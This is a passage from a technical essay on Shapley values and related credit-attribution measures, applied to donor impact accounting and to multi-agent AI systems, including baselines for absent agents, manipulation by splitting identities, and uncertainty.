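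He also illustrates the members of the family that treat all agents alike. The other agents stand at random points on a line from 0 to 1, and agent i joins those before it. If i always stands at 1, it joins everyone else, which gives its counterfactual contribution. If i always stands at the midpoint, each of the others is as likely to be before it as after it, which gives the Banzhaf value. If i's position is as random as everyone else's, this gives the Shapley value.

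The two measures differ in the weight they give each coalition size. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) calls the counterfactual contribution the leave-one-out value and gives it a weight of 1 on coalitions of size n − 1 and 0 on all others. The Shapley value puts a weight of 1/n on every size. In the programming team, the planner adds 0 to the empty coalition, 15 on average to a coalition of one, and 40 to a coalition of two. The corresponding figures are 30, 55 and 90 for the coder, and 0, 10 and 30 for the tester.

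| Measure | Weights on sizes 0, 1 and 2 | Planner | Coder | Tester | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth alone | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 17.50 | 57.50 | 12.50 | 87.50 |
| Shapley value | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 18.33 | 58.33 | 13.33 | 90 |
| Counterfactual contribution | 0, 0, 1 | 40 | 90 | 30 | 160 |

Only the Shapley value's row adds up to the team's 90 units. Weber states that, in general, the Shapley value is the only measure that treats all agents alike and always sums to the total. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) concludes that the other measures are therefore of limited use for sharing costs fairly.

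*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) restates another of Weber's theorems, which says that a probabilistic value is efficient if and only if it averages over joining orders. Counterfactual contribution fails this condition because it assumes that each agent joins last, and no order puts all the agents last.

Scaling the counterfactual contributions down to the right total doesn't remove the inconsistency. Weber compares this kind of rescaling to "adding apples and oranges", because the scaling factor combines different individuals' probabilities.

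No choice of weights can make up for badly chosen worths, though. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), which estimates these averages to explain the behaviour of machine-learning models, notes that what the averages mean depends on how the analyst defines v.

### Do the figures need to add up?

Defenders of the counterfactual contribution reply that nobody should add up the contributions of different agents. In the main example of *the counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a donor called Victoria hears about effective giving from Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income. She then gives $1 million to charities that Animal Charity Evaluators recommends. If any one of the three had been missing, the money would not have reached those charities, so each has a counterfactual contribution of $1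 million.

The post accepts all three figures but rejects the sum of $3 million. To assess Victoria's impact, we compare the actual world with one in which only she fails to act. To assess the three together, we compare it with a world in which none of them acts, and the difference is $1 million. Adding the separate figures would require one world in which all three alternatives hold at once, which is impossible because Victoria would have to do nothing and also do whatever she would have done without Giving What We Can.

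This argument is sound. The counterfactual contribution of a coalition S is v(N) − v(N without S), which need not equal the sum of its members' contributions. The counterfactual contribution of Newton and Leibniz as a pair is the whole of calculus.

The counterfactual contribution also has a clearer causal meaning than the Shapley value. AMF's counterfactual contribution of $1.2 million is the difference between two possible outcomes, and an evaluator can try to estimate it by asking the Gates Foundation about its other plans. AMF's Shapley value of $1.1 million is an average of two such differences, and no single comparison in the example yields it.

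Whether the figures need to add up to what the group can achieve depends on what they are for. Weber's chapter *Probabilistic values for games* (1988; online edition 2009) calls this property, known as efficiency, a natural requirement for dividing a group's wealth equitably. But he sees no reason to require it when players individually assess their own positions.

Impact reports are hard to place on either side of this line. An organisation may calculate its contribution to guide its own work, but donors then read the figure alongside other organisations' figures. If Giving What We Can and Animal Charity Evaluators each spent $600,000 to secure Victoria's $1 million gift, each could truthfully report a counterfactual gain of $1 million, which looks like a good return. But a donor who paid for both would have spent $1.2 million to secure $1 million. Each organisation's Shapley value is a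 third of the gift, or about $333,000, which is less than it spent.

The Forum post warns against adding up the counterfactual contributions of effective altruist organisations. One commenter replied that the problem is with the calculations organisations actually make, because a perfect calculation would include the effect on what others do with their money and would probably avoid the mistake. But if an organisation that raises money for other charities reports a return of 1.1 to 1, the commenter would expect a donor to do more good by giving to those charities directly.

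Counterfactual contributions can distort comparisons between causes even if nobody adds them up. In another of Sempere's examples, saving a life takes four parties, each of which is indispensable and spends $5,000. Each can report a cost of $5,000 per life, although saving another life would cost $20,000. If a different cause needed a hundred such parties, each could still report $5,000, while the true cost would be $500,000. Dividing each party's spending by its Shapley value gives the true cost in both causes. Sempere sees a practical obstacle, though, because an organisation in the four-party example that switches to Shapley values before the others will look four times less cost-effective than before.

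A reader of *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* objected to its example of undercounting, which sums the three vaccine teams' contributions. The reader compared this to concluding that the average input is worthless because the last one added nothing. To judge whether the three programmes together were worthwhile, a funder needs only v(N) and the total cost. The Shapley value becomes useful when the funder also has to divide v(N) among the teams.

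### A community as a single agent

If a community coordinates fully, perhaps it acts as a single agent and there is nothing to divide. The counterfactual contribution and the Shapley value are then both v(N), since a lone agent can join only the empty coalition. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* says that effective altruists already avoid part of the problem by viewing their movement as a single actor. The commenter who proposed that the vaccine teams talk and agree on who goes ahead was also treating the teams as one actor.

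On the earlier figures for the vaccines, one attempt has an expected net gain of 0.5 times the cost of an attempt, two have a gain of 0.25 times that cost, and three have a loss of 0.375 times that cost. A coordinated community would therefore make one attempt. It can decide this without calculating individual contributions, and both measures credit the community as a whole with the entire gain.

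Even when members of a community coordinate, their results still depend on agents outside it. The post points out that donated bed nets also depend on local partners who distribute them, health officials who collect malaria data, and households that use the nets. Suppose AMF and the Gates Foundation acted as one agent and bought nets worth $1.4 million, but the nets were useless without a local partner to hand them out. The funders together and the partner would each have a counterfactual contribution of $1.4 million and a Shapley value of $0.7 million. The commenter accepted that the Shapley value might help where there are too many parties to meet and agree, or where their goals differ.

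## Deciding what a group of AI agents is worth

The bed-net example gave the worth of every coalition, but with AI agents the analyst has to work it out. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that selects its action in every situation, and a simulator shows what happens when all the agents follow their policies. To find out what a coalition would produce without the others, the analyst has to run the simulator again. The other agents still have to do something in that run, even if they only stand still.

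The value v(S) depends on four things that the Shapley formula does not specify: what the absent agents do, what the members of S do, which outcome the analyst measures, and which parts of the system count as agents.

### What absent agents do

Suppose robots A and B deliver parcels in the same warehouse, and together they deliver 10 an hour. When B is absent from the group, it might idle in a corner, drive around at random or deliberately block A's way, and A then delivers 6, 4 or 1 an hour, respectively. When A is absent, B delivers 2 if A idles or drives at random, and 0 if A blocks its way. If both are absent, they deliver nothing.

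| The absent robot | A alone | B alone | Together | A's Shapley value | B's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idles | 6 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| drives at random | 4 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| obstructs | 1 | 0 | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Obstruction cuts A's solo output by 5 compared with idling, but it also cuts B's by 2, so A's share falls by only 1.5, half the difference.

An agent's baseline policy is the behaviour the analyst assumes for it when it is absent. The right baseline depends on the purpose of the analysis. A baseline of random driving shows what the robots' training added, while a baseline of an agent's previous version would show what an upgrade added. Assuming that an absent agent obstructs the others makes sense when agents have opposed aims and can threaten each other, but it makes little sense for two robots with the same owner.

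Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, tried three substitutes for an absent agent's action: no action, a random action, and the action of a randomly chosen coalition member. They took the third from methods that explain a model's predictions by replacing a missing input with a value from other data. Using a teammate's action changes what the analyst measures. If near-identical robots all make the same move, replacing one robot's action with a teammate's changes little, so each robot's contribution looks close to zero even if the team needs them all.

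Agents built on language models often contribute by sending messages, so an analyst can model an agent's absence by deleting its messages. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one such method, C3, which estimates the effect of a single message by replaying the collaboration without it. Leaving the message out corresponds to having the agent idle. Having a weaker model write the message instead would be a different baseline and could give the agent quite a different share.

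If two robots driving at random delivered one parcel an hour, the analyst would have to subtract 1 from every coalition's output to keep the worth of the empty coalition at 0. The shares would then add up to 9, the improvement over random driving.

### What members do

Calculating a coalition's worth also requires an assumption about its members' policy. Actual-policy worth assumes that they act as they do in the full team, while best-option worth assumes that they do the best they jointly can.

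Suppose A has learned to leave many of its parcels at a depot for B to collect. If B drives at random, those parcels stay there and A delivers 4. If A adapted to B's absence, it could deliver 8, and the best plan for both robots would deliver 12. B alone delivers 2 in either case. The actual-policy worths give A and B shares of 6 and 4, as before, and the best-option worths give them 9 and 3. B's share falls although the total rises, because A depended on B only out of habit.

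The best-option shares add up to 12, but the robots delivered 10, so these shares can't be used to divide credit for what happened. They would suit a planner who is deciding which robots to buy and will retrain whichever team they end up with.

Best-option worth never falls when an agent joins a coalition, because the larger coalition could always have the new agent keep following the baseline behaviour it had while absent. This means that no agent can have a negative Shapley value. Under actual-policy worth, an agent's Shapley value can be negative, because its real behaviour may be worse than the baseline.

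*SHAQ* (2021), which presents a training method for teams of agents, and the thesis *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) both use actual-policy worth. They assume that each agent's policy is an "inherent feature" that stays the same whichever coalition it joins. This avoids solving a separate optimisation problem for each non-empty coalition, as best-option worth requires. With ten agents, there would be 1,023 such problems. But a fixed policy may face situations that the agent never met in training, as when A waits for a partner that never comes.

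The thesis also assumes that a coalition's worth does not depend on the policies of agents outside it. This is false in the warehouse, where A alone delivers 6, 4 or 1 depending on what B does. Training methods often use a learned estimate of each coalition's worth instead of running the coalition, but the estimate still needs some assumption about the absent agents.

### A system with a random baseline

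MACIE (Multi-Agent Causal Intelligence Explainer; Weinberg, 2025), a system for explaining a team's results after training, combines actual-policy worth with a baseline policy. Its v(S) is the outcome when the agents in S follow their learned policies and the others follow the baseline. In the experiments, a baseline agent chooses uniformly at random among its actions.

MACIE first fits a causal model to records of past episodes to predict how the environment and the other agents would respond if one agent acted differently. It then replaces that agent's actions with random ones five times and averages the predicted outcomes. The agent's counterfactual contribution is the real outcome minus this average. MACIE estimates Shapley values by sampling 12 to 15 coalitions.

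| Task | Episodes | Mean outcome | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld: two agents reach goals on a 5 × 5 grid | 25 | 7.688 | 4.867, 5.333 |
| CoopNav: three agents cover landmarks without colliding | 20 | −73.435 | −6.604, −9.411, −10.461 |
| PredatorPrey: two predators pursue prey | 20 | 0.000 | −8.333, 3.333 |
| Traffic: three agents control traffic lights | 25 | −4.530 | −1.081, −0.543, −0.711 |

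In GridWorld, the shares add up to 10.20, more than the 7.69 the agents scored, because two random agents would have scored about −2.51. Seven of the ten agents have negative values, so a random agent would on average have done better in their place. Weinberg attributes this to the agents' simple greedy policies.

As a check on the method, Weinberg points out that the more skilful GridWorld agent got the larger share. Runs with different random seeds also gave nearly the same values, with a standard deviation below 0.05. This is evidence that the estimates are stable, but not that they are correct. The experiments include no task with known correct shares, no extensively trained agents and no team of more than three. The claim that MACIE is much faster than competing methods rests on runtimes that Weinberg estimated from published results. Sampling saved no work, since even three agents form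 only eight coalitions.

Some of the reported figures conflict. For GridWorld, the counterfactual contributions are 4.87 and 5.33 in one passage and 4.20 and 5.80 in another. With two agents, the gap between their Shapley values must equal the gap between their counterfactual contributions. The second pair has a gap of 1.60, but the Shapley values differ by only 0.47, so that pair and the Shapley values can't come from the same coalition worths. Weinberg's discussion also describes the Traffic agents' contributions as positive, although all three are negative in the results.

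MACIE's synergy index compares the team's outcome with the sum of the outcomes when each agent is active alone. It does not subtract the baseline outcome, so its value depends on where the outcome scale puts zero. Suppose random play scores −50 and none of three agents makes any difference. The team scores −50, the three solo runs sum to −150, and the index is −2. It should be 0, because the agents do not interact.

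### Measuring certainty instead of reward

MACIE's tasks come with a reward to divide, but when there is none, the analyst needs something else to measure. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) measures an agent's effect on its teammates' decisions, using a method called Intended Cooperation Values. The method is based on the idea that an agent can help its teammates by making it clearer what they should do. In the paper's opening example, one player steps on a key that opens a lock, and the other becomes more likely to take the path behind the lock.

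The agents choose their actions simultaneously, but the method processes the actions one at a time, in a random order. When it reaches agent i, only i's part of the state changes. The coalition C consists of the agents that come later in the order. Agent i's marginal contribution is the change in some quantity ν for this coalition:

ν(C, state after i acts) − ν(C, state before i acts).

The agent's Intended Cooperation Value is the average of these changes over all time steps and over all orders in which i is not last.

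One version of ν measures certainty. For each later agent, it takes the log of the number of actions minus the entropy of that agent's policy, then adds up the results. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads probability over the actions. A teammate with four equally likely actions has an entropy of 2 bits and a certainty of 0. If agent i's move rules out two of those actions and leaves the others equally likely, the entropy drops to 1 bit and i gets 1 bit of credit. A second version of ν measures consensus, meaning how similarly i and its teammates would act in each other's positions. A third uses the agents' learned estimates of their future reward and is the standard of comparison.

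Like the Shapley value, the result is an average over orders, but here the coalition stays the same while the state changes, and the result doesn't divide a total among the agents. With two agents, each one's value is its effect on the other, and the two effects need not add up to what the team achieved. The method needs no explicit baseline for absent agents, though in effect it compares each action with staying put for one step.

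Selmonaj and colleagues tested the method on three games. In one, a foraging game, all the agents must surround the same apple and load it together. Over 500 episodes, actions that made teammates more certain also tended to raise the estimated reward, so certainty was a reasonable stand-in for estimated reward in this game.

This does not hold in the game of Tag, also with 500 episodes. As the predators approach, the prey become more certain about what to do, but their estimated reward falls. For example, an animal with only one escape route is certain where to run, but is easier to catch than one with several.

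The third game was simulated football. Shortly before one goal, the scorer's teammates made the scorer more decisive. On average over 50 episodes, however, neither teammates nor opponents noticeably affected the certainty or estimated reward of the player with the ball. Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that the measures do not strictly match in football, and suggest using knowledge of the game to interpret them.

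All of these comparisons are with reward estimates that the agents learned, and most are plots. Selmonaj and colleagues did not remove an agent to see whether its team did worse. They also assumed that every agent sees the full state of the game. They expect the values to be less accurate when agents see only part of it, because an agent's action cannot influence a teammate that does not notice it.

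### What counts as an agent

MACIE's PredatorPrey task has two predators as agents and leaves the prey in the environment. An analyst who counted the prey too would get different shares. This is one of the weaknesses that Sempere has in mind when he lists four reasonable properties that the Shapley value lacks:

- Irrelevance of cabals: if several agents merge into one, its share equals the sum of theirs.
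- Agency agnosticism: the shares do not depend on which things the analyst regards as agents. Sempere would like a rule that need not distinguish between Newton and the apple that fell on him.
- Protection against parasites: an agent that puts in more effort gets more credit.
- Elegance in happenstance: the rule detects cases where luck rescued a bad decision, like the wasteful project that a second party saved.

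No rule can satisfy all four Shapley axioms and also have any of these properties, because only the Shapley value satisfies the axioms and it has none of the properties. Sempere calls this an impossibility theorem.

In his parasite example, Peter hears about a project that takes $1,000 and 100 hours and tells Anna, who supplies all the money and time. If neither could have done it without the other, each gets half the credit. They would also get half each if Peter had put in $500 and 50 hours, because v depends on who takes part and not on how much money or time each puts in. An AI agent that only forwards a request to a more capable agent can earn half the credit in the same way.

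Shapley values violate agency agnosticism just as easily. If two agents are both needed for a task and the analyst also counts the database they rely on as an agent, each original agent's share drops from a half to a third.

### Merging, splitting and copying

Sempere writes that the Shapley value gives agents an incentive to split as much as possible. This is true of indispensable agents. Three indispensable agents get 1/3 of the value each. If one of them splits into two indispensable parts, there are four agents with 1/4 each, so the two parts get 1/2 between them. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows that, in general, when one of n indispensable agents splits into k indispensable parts, its share is multiplied by nk/(n + k − 1). An agent that splits into enough indispensable parts therefore gets nearly all of the value.

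Sempere's claim is too strong, because merging can also increase the agents' combined Shapley value. Suppose there are three agents, and a coalition is worth 1 if it includes at least two of them and 0 otherwise. Each agent's Shapley value is 1/3. If two of them merge, the merged agent has a majority by itself and the third agent adds nothing, so the pair's share rises from 2/3 to 1.

The surpluses from the uniqueness proof determine which way the incentive goes. Two members of a group of s agents get 2/s of its surplus between them. If they merge, the group has s − 1 members and the merged agent gets 1/(s − 1). Merging therefore changes their joint share by

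−Σ [(s − 2)/(s(s − 1))] × (surplus of S),

where the sum runs over the coalitions that contain both. Positive surpluses in groups of three or more reward staying separate, and negative ones reward merging. In the majority game each pair has a surplus of 1 and the trio has a surplus of −2, so a merger gains 2/6, or 1/3. In the programming team the trio has a surplus of 10, so any two members would lose 1.67 by merging. In the card game it would make no difference.

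Splitting can even lower a player's total share. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) describes a player whose share drops from 1/2 to 1/6 after it splits into five. The same drop occurs when two parties have five votes each and a motion needs six. Both parties are indispensable, but if one breaks up into five single voters, the other needs only one of them, and the five have a combined share of 1/6. For the voting games it studies, *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) proves that large players who split cannot raise their combined Shapley value above twice their share of the votes.

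These incentives matter more for software than for people. A developer can easily divide an AI agent into a planner and an executor, or start a second copy of it, and an evaluator may not notice that both have the same owner. Copying an agent has a different effect from splitting it. If two agents are both indispensable and the owner of one adds a copy that could take its place, the shares are the same as with one employer and two applicants, so the agent and its copy together get 1/3 instead of 1/2. But if either of the two agents could do the whole job, as with Newton and Leibniz, adding a copy raises the owner's share from 1/2 to 2/3.

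| Starting game | Change | Shapley value before and after | Banzhaf value before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents, all indispensable | One splits into two indispensable parts | 1/3, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Three agents, any two suffice | Two merge | 2/3, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Two agents, both indispensable | One adds a copy | 1/2, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Two agents, either suffices | One adds a copy | 1/2, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |

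The Banzhaf value doesn't change in any of these cases. It gives each member of a group of s agents 1/2ˢ⁻¹ of the group's surplus, so two members get 1/2ˢ⁻² between them, which is what a merged agent gets in a group of s − 1. Merging therefore leaves the total unchanged for every pair in every game.

The Banzhaf index's invariance for pairs doesn't extend to larger mergers. Burnat and Davidson calculate that if one of two indispensable agents splits into three indispensable parts, the parts' combined Banzhaf value is 3/8, down from 1/2 for the original agent. Three such agents would therefore gain by merging. Sempere says that the index has irrelevance of cabals because it applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, but merging changes the agents' combined value in this example, which has such outcomes, and the invariance for pairs does not require them. He also describes the index as the Shapley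 value with a different normalising constant, but the two weight coalitions of each size differently.

The Banzhaf value doesn't solve the problem of paying agents either, because the agents' values don't always add up to the group's worth. Scaling them to fit that total brings back the incentive to split. If two agents are both indispensable, one can then raise its share from 1/2 to 2/3 by splitting in two, just as it can with the Shapley value.

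### Can evaluators prevent manipulation?

Burnat and Davidson study payments to people who supply training data and can register under several names. They prove that paying every registered name its exact Shapley value cannot stop suppliers from gaining by adding names. The same applies to AI agents. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes dividing a system's reward among language-model agents by Shapley value, and claims that this rules out "credit inflation or free-riding". The shares add up to the reward, but an owner who splits one indispensable agent into two can still get a larger share.

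A fee for each identity would limit splitting. If one of two indispensable agents splits, its second identity adds 1/6 of the total to its owner's share, its third adds 1/12 and its fourth adds 1/20. With a fee of 10 per cent of the total, a second identity would still be profitable but a third would not. Honest owners who need several agents would also have to pay the fee.

Sempere suggests making a canonical list of agents and defining a group's share as the sum of its members' shares. In the majority game, two agents on the list would get 2/3 between them whether or not they merged. His most speculative version lists moments of consciousness as the agents, so a person would get credit roughly in proportion to how many necessary moments they contributed. This would also help against parasites, though he admits that nobody can calculate it.

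It is hard to decide which pieces of software to list as agents. A single AI product may consist of one model, five specialised agents and dozens of running copies. If two products are both indispensable, but one is listed as a single agent and the other as five agents that are each indispensable, the first product gets 1/6 of the value and the second gets 5/6. A fixed list stops owners from gaining by reorganising their products later, but it gives them a strong reason to lobby over how the evaluator draws it up.

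Guillermo Owen's value for games with groups instead makes the owner the unit. It averages marginal contributions only over orders in which each group's members arrive consecutively. If one company owns the planner and the coder in the programming team, four of the six orders qualify. The planner gets 17.50, the coder 57.50 and the tester 15. The company's total of 75 is what a single merged agent would get.

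An agent no longer gains by splitting if its parts stay in the same group. If one of three indispensable agents splits in two, its group still gets 1/3 and each part gets 1/6. But agents can still gain by forming a group, since two agents that form one in the majority game would again get everything.

The evaluator also has to know which agents belong together. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls splitting a group's data among several apparently separate groups a "shell company attack". According to Burnat and Davidson, the paper's remedy protects against regrouping a fixed set of data, but not against adding copies or altered versions of that data.

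Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to group similar data into clusters and treat each cluster as a single player. In tests on synthetic classification tasks, suppliers who submitted duplicates or near-duplicates under extra names earned 1.74 times what they would have earned honestly under the ordinary Shapley value, and 0.96 times with clustering. But clustering by similarity can't detect when an agent has been split into parts that have nothing in common, such as a planner and an executor. To detect those splits, the evaluator needs evidence of who owns each agent, such as linked accounts or licence records.

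## The Shapley value under uncertainty

Even after an analyst has decided who the agents are and what absent agents do, a coalition's worth may depend on luck. The three vaccine teams could not know which of them would succeed. Expected utility theory averages over possible outcomes, the Shapley value averages over joining orders, and the result is the same whichever average we take first.

### Averaging games and averaging shares

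Suppose that one of several states of the world will occur. State k has probability pₖ, and coalition S would produce vₖ(S) in it. The expected game v̄ gives each coalition its expected worth, which is the sum of pₖ × vₖ(S) over the states. If w(S) is the Shapley weight for joining coalition S, then

φᵢ(v̄) = Σ w(S) × [v̄(S ∪ {i}) − v̄(S)] = Σ pₖ × φᵢ(vₖ),

where the first sum runs over the coalitions without i and the second over the states. The proof takes one step. Each v̄ is a weighted sum over the states, and because all the sums are finite, we can add up the coalitions first and the states last. An agent's Shapley value in the expected game is therefore the expectation of its Shapley values in the separate states.

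We can check this with the vaccines. Suppose a vaccine is worth 1 however many teams develop one, and each of the three teams has an independent 50 per cent chance of success. Before the attempts, the three teams together have an expected worth of 0.875, so each team's equal share is 0.875/3, or about 0.29. After the attempts, the successful teams divide the 1 equally and the others get nothing. A given team succeeds half the time, and it then has no successful rivals with probability 1/4, one with probability 1/2 and two with probability 1/4. Its expected share is 0.5 × (1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/3), which is also about 0.29. The proof holds even if the chances are not independent. If the same scientific obstacle could stop all three teams, both figures would change by the same amount.

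This property is called linearity. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes it as the value commuting with affine combinations of games, which include probability-weighted averages. Any other fixed-weight average of marginal contributions is also linear, but scaled counterfactual contributions are not. For example, if two vaccine teams succeed, every counterfactual contribution is zero, so the contributions can't be scaled, although before the attempts the scaled shares were 0.29 each.

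Researchers who explain machine-learning models already rely on linearity. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) considers stochastic cooperative games, in which each coalition's worth is random. It assumes all the randomness comes from a variable outside the game, so every coalition has a definite worth once that variable is fixed. Some explanation methods then calculate Shapley values for the expected game. But what is a coalition worth in a given state if its members had to act without knowing the state?

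### When an agent contributes information

Suppose that A can bet on one of two equally likely states and wins 10 if the bet is right. B knows the state but cannot bet. Alone, A wins 5 in expectation and B wins nothing, but together they are sure to win 10. B's Shapley value is therefore half of the 5 that it adds to A, or 2.5.

After the event, we can work out what A would have produced alone by using either the bet that A would actually have made or the best bet in hindsight.

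| Assessment | A alone | Together | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| After the event, A's own guess right | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| After the event, A's own guess wrong | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| After the event, A's best bet in hindsight | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A's own guess is right half the time, so averaging over the guesses gives B (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, as before. If we instead use the bet that is best in hindsight, B gets 0 in both states and so 0 on average. Linearity still holds, but the average of the hindsight games is a game in which A can win 10 alone, a position A was never in.

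The error comes from choosing a bet separately for each state. The best single bet wins 5 on average, but an agent that could pick the best bet in each state would win 10. The difference of 5 is the value of knowing the state. The hindsight calculation treats A as already having this knowledge, so B adds nothing. With ten equally likely states, A alone would win only 1 on average and B's share would rise to 4.5, but B's share in hindsight would still be 0. An analyst who uses best-option worth therefore has to define "the best they jointly could" as the best given what the coalition's members know. Otherwise, agents that only forecast, test or warn will appear worthless.

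The analyst also has to know what A would have guessed without B's help. Sempere runs into this problem when he considers calculating Shapley values for forecasters who read one another's predictions. We would have to know what a forecaster would have said after seeing only some of the others' predictions, and people can't forget what they have read. He points out that we could make bots forget.

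### Whose information counts

Averaging over outcomes also protects an honest adviser from blame for bad luck. Suppose B is right only 80 per cent of the time and A always follows B's advice. The pair now expects to win 8, and B's share before the event is (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5. After the event, B's share is 5 if its advice corrected a wrong guess, −5 if it changed a right guess to a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The −5 case happens one time in ten, and if we judged B on that case alone, we would blame it for advice that A was right to follow.

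Sempere deals with such cases by averaging the Shapley value over possible outcomes, an idea he does not claim is original. The probabilities in this average can come from the agent's information or from the evaluator's.

An agent's share can be positive or negative depending on whether we use the agent's probabilities, the evaluator's or the actual outcome. Suppose a founder spends 20 on a project that is worthless unless a second party rescues it, in which case it produces 100. If the rescuer turns up, the founder alone is worth −20, the rescuer alone 0 and the pair 80, so the founder's share is 30. If nobody turns up, the founder's share is −20. The rescuer did turn up. The founder had been 90 per cent sure of this, but the evaluator thinks the evidence at the time supported only 5 per cent.

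| Basis of assessment | Chance of a rescue | Founder's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | – | 30 |
| Founder's information | 90% | 25 |
| Evaluator's information | 5% | −17.5 |

Averaging over the agent's own information rewards good intentions and punishes bad ones, however unrealistic the agent's beliefs were. Sempere would use it to punish people who are evil but incompetent, and to celebrate well-meant but misguided acts, such as those of small children. Averaging over the evaluator's information also rewards competence. A capable entrepreneur who was unlucky gets credit, and a capable wrongdoer whose plan failed gets blame.

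Both versions need more detail than Sempere gives. By the time of the assessment, the evaluator knows that the rescuer came. If the average used that knowledge, the chance of a rescue would be 100 per cent and the founder's share would be 30 again. The evaluator therefore has to ignore the outcome and anything else learned later. Elsewhere in the same post, Sempere mentions the information that a reasonable agent ought to have had, which is probably the standard he needs.

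If we assess each agent by its own beliefs, the shares may also fail to add up to the expected total. On the founder's probabilities, the founder's share is 25 and the rescuer's is 45, for an expected total of 70. On the evaluator's, the shares are −17.5 and 2.5, for a total of −15. If the rescuer, like the evaluator, had put the chance at 5 per cent, assessing each agent by its own beliefs would give shares of 25 and 2.5. Their sum, 27.5, matches neither total. Averaging preserves efficiency only if the same probabilities are used for every agent.

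Using the agent's own beliefs also gives an overconfident agent a higher score than a realistic one and no incentive to check its facts. Sempere himself warns that rewarding something other than outcomes can encourage incompetence.

### Agents that dislike risk

So far we have averaged amounts of value, but an expected-utility agent averages utilities. The two methods give the same result only if the agent's utility rises in proportion to its share. A risk-averse agent gains less utility from each additional unit of value, so it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average.

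In the earlier bet where B always knows the state, suppose the agents receive their shares after the event, based on A's own guess. A then gets 10 or 5 with equal probability, an average of 7.5. If A's utility is the square root of its share, the utility of its expected share is √7.5, or 2.74, but its expected utility is (√10 + √5)/2, or 2.70. A would therefore accept as little as about 7.29 for certain instead. B gets 5 or 0, and with the same utility function would accept as little as 1.25 for certain, half of its expected share.

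The pair is sure to win 10, so all of the risk comes from the payment rule. If the agents agree on 7.5 and 2.5 before A guesses, their expected shares stay the same and both are better off. Linearity guarantees the same expected shares whether they settle before or after the event, but it does not make risk-averse agents indifferent between the two.

If B is right only 80 per cent of the time, the pair wins either 10 or nothing, and someone has to bear that risk. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026), a survey of such models, contrasts an early one by Charnes and Granot, which assumes that players are risk-neutral, with one by Suijs and colleagues that allows other attitudes to risk. The survey describes an allocation in two parts, the first dividing the expected worth and the second the remaining risk. In the bet, the expected shares are 6.5 for A and 1.5 for B. If only A dislikes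 risk, B can promise A a fixed 6.5. B then gets 3.5 when they win and −6.5 when they lose, which still averages 1.5. The Shapley value determines the first part of the allocation, but the second depends on how well each player can bear a loss.

### Beliefs instead of Shapley weights

An agent may also be unsure who else will take part. If it assigns a probability to each coalition of the others, its expected counterfactual contribution is

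Σ P(S) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where P(S) is its probability that exactly the agents in S take part without it. This is one of Weber's probabilistic values, with the agent's beliefs in place of the Shapley weights. Suppose that a job worth 15 needs two agents. An agent that is 90 per cent confident in its partner expects to add 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. Its Shapley value is 7.5, which is what it would expect to add if it put the chance at 50 per cent.

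We can also account for the partner's unreliability by including the 10 per cent chance that it fails to appear in the pair's worth. The pair then has an expected worth of 13.5, and by linearity each agent has an expected Shapley value of 6.75. The agent expects the output to be 13.5 higher if it takes part, and it can claim 6.75 of that as its share. Which figure it should use to decide whether to take part is a separate question.

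With three or more agents, the Shapley weights match the beliefs of an agent that thinks the others each take part independently with the same probability, but regards every value of that probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. No single fixed probability would give these weights. Under the planner's weights, each of the other two agents takes part half the time, but both take part a third of the time, whereas independent coin tosses would give a quarter.

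An agent that knows nothing about the others could justify either the Shapley weights or the Banzhaf weights, depending on whether it treats all joining orders or all coalitions as equally likely. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) cites a result by Faigle and Voss that the Shapley value has the largest entropy among the probabilistic values. This is true of the probabilities of joining orders, which the Shapley value makes equally likely. It cannot refer to the probabilities of coalitions, because the Banzhaf value makes those equally likely and so gives them the largest possible entropy.

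A planner that is confident the others will turn up would use neither. For example, if it thinks the coder and the tester each have an independent 90 per cent chance of turning up, it expects to add 0.09 × 30 + 0.81 × 40 = 35.10, almost twice its Shapley value.

### Roth's theorem

Alvin Roth started from the agent's preferences instead. In his later chapter, *The expected utility of playing a game* (1988; online edition 2009), he writes that the question arose when he first taught a graduate course in game theory. He could not explain to his students which comparisons the Shapley value would justify if it was a utility, as Shapley had suggested.

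Roth's answer starts with preferences over positions. A position (v, i) means being agent i in the game v, and a person can prefer one position to another. *The Degree Measure as Utility Function over Positions in Networks* (van den Brink and Rusinowska, 2017) applies Roth's method to networks and gives the example of choosing between the top of a small organisation and a middle manager's post in a large one. The preferences also cover lotteries over positions. If they meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, some utility function U(v, i) represents them.

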